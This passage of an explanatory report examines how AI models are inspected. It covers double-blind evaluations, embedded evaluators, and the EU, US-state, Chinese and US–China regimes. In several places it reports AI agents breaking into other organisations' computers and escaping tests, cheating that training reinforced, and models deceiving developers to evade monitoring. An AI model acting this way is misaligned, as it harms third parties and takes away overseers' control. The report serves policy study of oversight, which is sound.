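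The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the model and deliver the results. Trask and colleagues were mainly interested in whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation, and they did not try to break the chip's security. They also left open how to hide a model's design and how to stop information leaking through the timing of messages between chips in a larger cluster. OpenMined itself later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had missed its central goal because neither side had any real secrets at stake.

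A trial in the summer of 2026 did use real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes two tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a sealed H100 in Google's cloud. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and in the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind say that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

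Parts of the programs were also secret, which made it harder for the two sides to approve them. The solution was to hide the sensitive code but let it call only approved functions, none of which could send anything over a network. An evaluator could then approve a program without reading all of it, knowing that it could not leak the questions.

MINT Research reports that the trial did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that some of Gemini's code would remain uninspected, because converting all of it would have taken too much engineering. Google's own services also verified the evidence that the sealed machine was running the agreed software. AVERI decrypted and graded its results alone, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a score, so the public learned that the method had worked but not how safe the model was.

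These arrangements may be good enough for a regulator or an independent tester that mainly wants to keep its test questions out of the next training run. But a rival state would have to trust Google's cloud, Google's verification service and the chip's manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which tested a similar method on Amazon's cloud, lists several ways to attack sealed machines, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The jointly controlled machines in Cankaya's design would depend less on any single company, but they are still a proposal.

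Secrecy also lowers the quality of a test, because a developer that can't see the questions or the answers can't point out a faulty question or suggest a setting that would improve the model's performance. For the same reason, a state accused on the basis of a secret test would find it hard to defend itself. The parties could let a jointly chosen expert examine disputed questions, though the expert would then learn some of the inspector's secrets.

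### Outside evaluators inside the company

Another option is to let a few trusted people see the secrets. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges were less than a month old in early October, so shorter and looser arrangements are a better guide to what embedded evaluators could achieve.

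Anthropic had already worked with American and British government testers over a long period, with daily contact during critical phases. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company says this let the testers get to know its systems and find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single test. This is the company's own account, but the reasoning is plausible. A resident inspector could also notice changes made after an inspection, which a visiting inspector would miss.

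Residents can still investigate only what the company lets them see. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced it. The investigators could reconstruct the agents' actions in great detail but could not examine their training, one of the most likely causes.

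Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training as it happens, because a model might show signs of deception halfway through and learn to hide them before release. MINT Research describes its proposal for three levels of access:

- Evaluators test intermediate versions of the model, on machines the developer controls.
- They also examine the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks and the model's attempts at them.
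- They review every change the developer made during training and how it responded to warning signs.

Each level reveals more than the last about how the company builds its models. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal, but the gap in the OpenAI investigation supports its argument.

Inspectors' independence depends partly on how they are funded. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, although it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. A resident inspector would need similar protection, because a company that can end the arrangement at any time has a lot of power over its inspectors.

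The right to publish matters just as much, because if resident evaluators could report only to the company, the public would have to rely on the company's word. Companies have good reason to remove trade secrets from a report, but they could use the same power to remove an embarrassing finding. A contract could let the company remove technical details while leaving evaluators free to publish their conclusions and to say when a removal has weakened the supporting evidence.

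Finding people both sides trust would be much harder in an agreement between states. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies could not penetrate it, and the inspections in Iraq did not meet the second condition. AI Frontiers proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, but these inspectors would report to the governments from which the companies' secrets need protection. The host could search the inspectors' bags and computers when they left, but it could not make them forget what they had learned.

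## Which objects do current laws and agreements inspect?

A company can end an evaluation it agreed to voluntarily, but a law can make inspection mandatory. Such a law has to specify which developers it covers, what they must show, and who may check. By December 2026, the European Union, China and several American states had passed laws that specify this for general-purpose AI, and each requires inspection of different objects. The White House's accord with AI companies and the dialogue between the United States and China were much vaguer.

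### Europe starts with compute

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, largely by training compute. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act. Its July 2025 guidelines for the lower tier treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The compute figure is indicative, so a larger model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather stays outside the tier.

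A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, called a provider, must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers list their main datasets and the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much they took from each. Small companies may list fewer domains. A newspaper can use the list to find out whether a developer copied much of its site. An inspector looking for dangerous biology in the training data would learn little, because the summary doesn't name individual documents, and a small site with a few relevant papers would probably not reach the top 10%.

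Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, but also anyone who adds a dangerous skill with a little fine-tuning.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the upper tier consists of models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and may then argue that its model is an exception.

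The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises as those models improve. The compute figure is a fixed proxy for that standard, though the Commission can change it without a new law. Erben and colleagues advised raising it tenfold, but it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text of July 2026.

### From compute to capability and use

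The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision, whatever the compute. An annex lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in capability tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be large once 10,000 registered businesses have access
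- the number of registered end users

The European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The number of users matters for other harms, such as biased hiring, where a mediocre model may do more damage than a highly capable one if many more employers use it. Account records make users fairly easy to count, except for people who run a downloaded model themselves.

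According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Training compute has become a weaker predictor since legislators wrote that, so the European Commission will probably need to use its power to decide on models individually more often. This takes a lot of work, because the Commission has to justify its decision for each model instead of relying on a declared compute figure.

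Once a model is in the upper tier, compute matters less. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any risks found. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. An inspector checking compliance with these duties looks at the model's capabilities before release and its outputs afterwards.

Other parts of the Act regulate uses, regardless of the model. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law on digital services to question Google, Apple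 and Meta about how such apps reach users. Providers of a banned app have to advertise it to find customers, so an inspector can look for it in an app store without examining the model.

The Act also sets duties for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

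### What the Commission may demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers include evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

An inquiry under the EU AI Act normally begins with documents. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer. Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the documents were not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult a board of member states.

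The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order access to a developer's valuable trade secrets. Testers may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This helps keep the test questions secret, but the testers still need to confirm that the logging is off or run the weights on their own machines.

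Outside experts may do the testing. The Commission has to check what contracts these experts have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence, before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are strong for inspecting capabilities and weaker for checking training compute. The regulation's open-ended list of forms of access covers a finished model and the machines that host it, but doesn't mention chip records from the training run or a way to rerun part of it. The Commission therefore depends mainly on the provider's documents and the threat of a fine to enforce the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. This hardly matters when a developer admits to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it matters more when one declares 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under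 the threshold.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The first four months

The AI Office's first formal requests for information date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The trade blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than thirty companies received requests, about one for every member of the evaluation unit. It says that some requests concerned safety and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly those sent to companies that had not published a training summary. The AI Office also opened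 a channel for whistleblowers.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken into other organisations' computers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, on two rounds of questions. In the first, the Commission asked the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored models after release. In the second, on 6 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

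Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies required to report incidents can't give a regulator information they don't have.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had fined neither company and had so far inspected only documents.

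Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took the view that the Act starts to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market.

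Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies win this argument, the Commission's powers will be widest over models that customers use and much weaker over the tests in which the agents escaped.

### American states and the company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, as well as those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

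The choice of compute threshold can greatly change a developer's duties. For the earlier example of a 20,000-chip run using 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report incidents under EU rules, but would have no duties under California's SB 53.

A large developer in California must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain which capabilities the company would consider catastrophic, how it tests for them, how it protects its weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any.

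Every few months the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. This is a useful addition because it is unclear how Europe's law applies to internal models, although the state again receives the company's own account.

SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger, but it defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the law required a report.

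Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, while a fine in Europe can reach 3%. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it gives no agency the power to test a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it now uses the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million and also relies on published plans. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

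Neither law requires an outsider to check that a company follows its plan. Illinois's SB 315 does, through annual independent audits from 2028. These audits mostly check the company's conduct. If a company has promised to test every model for hacking ability before release, the auditor can look for the test records, the release date and the name of whoever approved the release. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or decide whether it is dangerous.

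This makes the fact much easier to establish. Such an audit also stays current, because companies rewrite their plans as models change. How well it tracks risk depends entirely on the plan. A company that promises little can pass easily, while a safer company may fail because it promised a lot. When the wording is vague, as in OpenAI's threshold for hacking, an auditor can check little except whether somebody at the company considered the question.

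California passed laws on independent verifiers and auditors in 2026. States have reason to regulate inspectors as well as developers, because a company will otherwise be tempted to hire the least rigorous auditor.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The revenue figure in the state laws reflects a wider argument about what regulators should look at. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law target the few companies at the frontier and regulate how they behave as organisations. A company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the law applies to it.

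Proponents of regulating companies argue that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. In their view, compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and the same weights may be harmless or dangerous depending on the software around them. Much of the risk also arises before there is a product to examine, for instance when thieves steal weights or a company lets an unreleased model work freely on the company's own research. Rules about uses would miss these dangers too, and would burden many ordinary businesses. A company's security, internal controls and honesty with its regulator, by contrast, affect all its models. Banking supervisors already work this way, examining how a bank manages risk as well as its individual loans.

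The events of 2026 support inspecting internal activity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were not products, and a capability test of a finished model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had let tests continue despite warnings.

One objection to company-based rules is that dangerous models may come from companies too small for the rules to cover. Such rules may give society about a year to prepare before small developers catch up with the leaders, but they still exempt those developers once they do. Regulators could keep a capability test for such cases, as the EU does.

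A trigger based on revenue misses a well-funded laboratory with no customers. One based on research spending would catch it, but accountants can dispute what counts as AI research, and a company could move some of the spending to a partner. Revenue is one of the easiest facts to establish because ordinary financial audits cover it. It is also one of the least directly related to risk, since it reflects a company's sales more than what its models can do in areas such as virology.

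Company-based rules also depend on legal authority over companies. A military laboratory has a budget rather than revenue, and its government will not publish the laboratory's internal controls. In an agreement between states, such rules could at most help each government make its own developers comply.

### China tests the service

China's main rules, the interim measures on generative AI of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exclude companies that develop or use a model without offering it publicly. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, regardless of how much compute the model used.

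A technical document from February 2024, since succeeded by a national standard, set numerical criteria for the assessment. It listed 31 risks, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and the rights of other people.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
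| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The test in the last row is unusual because it penalises a provider that passes the other tests by refusing everything. The training data is also inspected, but the filing focuses mainly on what the public will see. Officials can check much of that by using the service themselves, so they rely less on what the company reports than California does.

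The pass marks fit their purpose, since a regulator concerned with the general tone of public services may tolerate unacceptable answers to a tenth of awkward questions. The same margin would be useless for a rule about weapons, because even one helpful answer could be too many. The filing also would not reveal what a laboratory does with a model it has not released, which is what a rival state would most want to know.

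### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Like the Illinois audits, these commitments concern the company's conduct and do not limit compute or capabilities.

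The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An auditor could still be useful if the companies published the findings, because customers, investors and regulators could act on them. If each company chooses its auditor and keeps the report private, the public will have to take the audit on trust.

### Washington and Beijing

In September the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI", but both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

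Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and establishing the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

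Trump and Xi discussed AI at their talks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

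The two leaders discussed AI in November. It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held a separate session, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone discussed verification. Sharing methods for testing models would not show either side what the other had built, but it would be a modest step towards verification, because inspectors from two countries can't agree on a result if they measure differently.

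The one substantive commitment is among the hardest to check because it concerns how officers use AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether a human approved an order after two seconds or after an hour of thought.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, with some exceptions under licence, and it tightened the restrictions days before the summit. Chips are the one object it can act on without China's consent, and export controls need no inspectors in Chinese data centres. But the controls give China a reason to conceal how many chips it has, which is the first number an inspector under a compute agreement would ask for.

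### The regimes compared

The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Regime | What triggers a duty | What the party must show | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or a Commission decision based on capabilities or impact | Model tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The AI Office and outside experts, with access to weights and code |
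| EU AI Act, banned uses | Selling or using a forbidden system | That the system does not fall under a ban | National authorities and the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports | The attorney general, with no power to test models |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same two figures | A published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
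| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Being a large developer | Conduct that matches its safety commitments | An independent auditor, every year |
| China, generative AI measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Sampled training data, test answers and refusals | The Cyberspace Administration, which can use the service itself |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor, without legal force |
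| US–China dialogue | A serious AI incident, once the channel works | Nothing that either side has published | Nobody |
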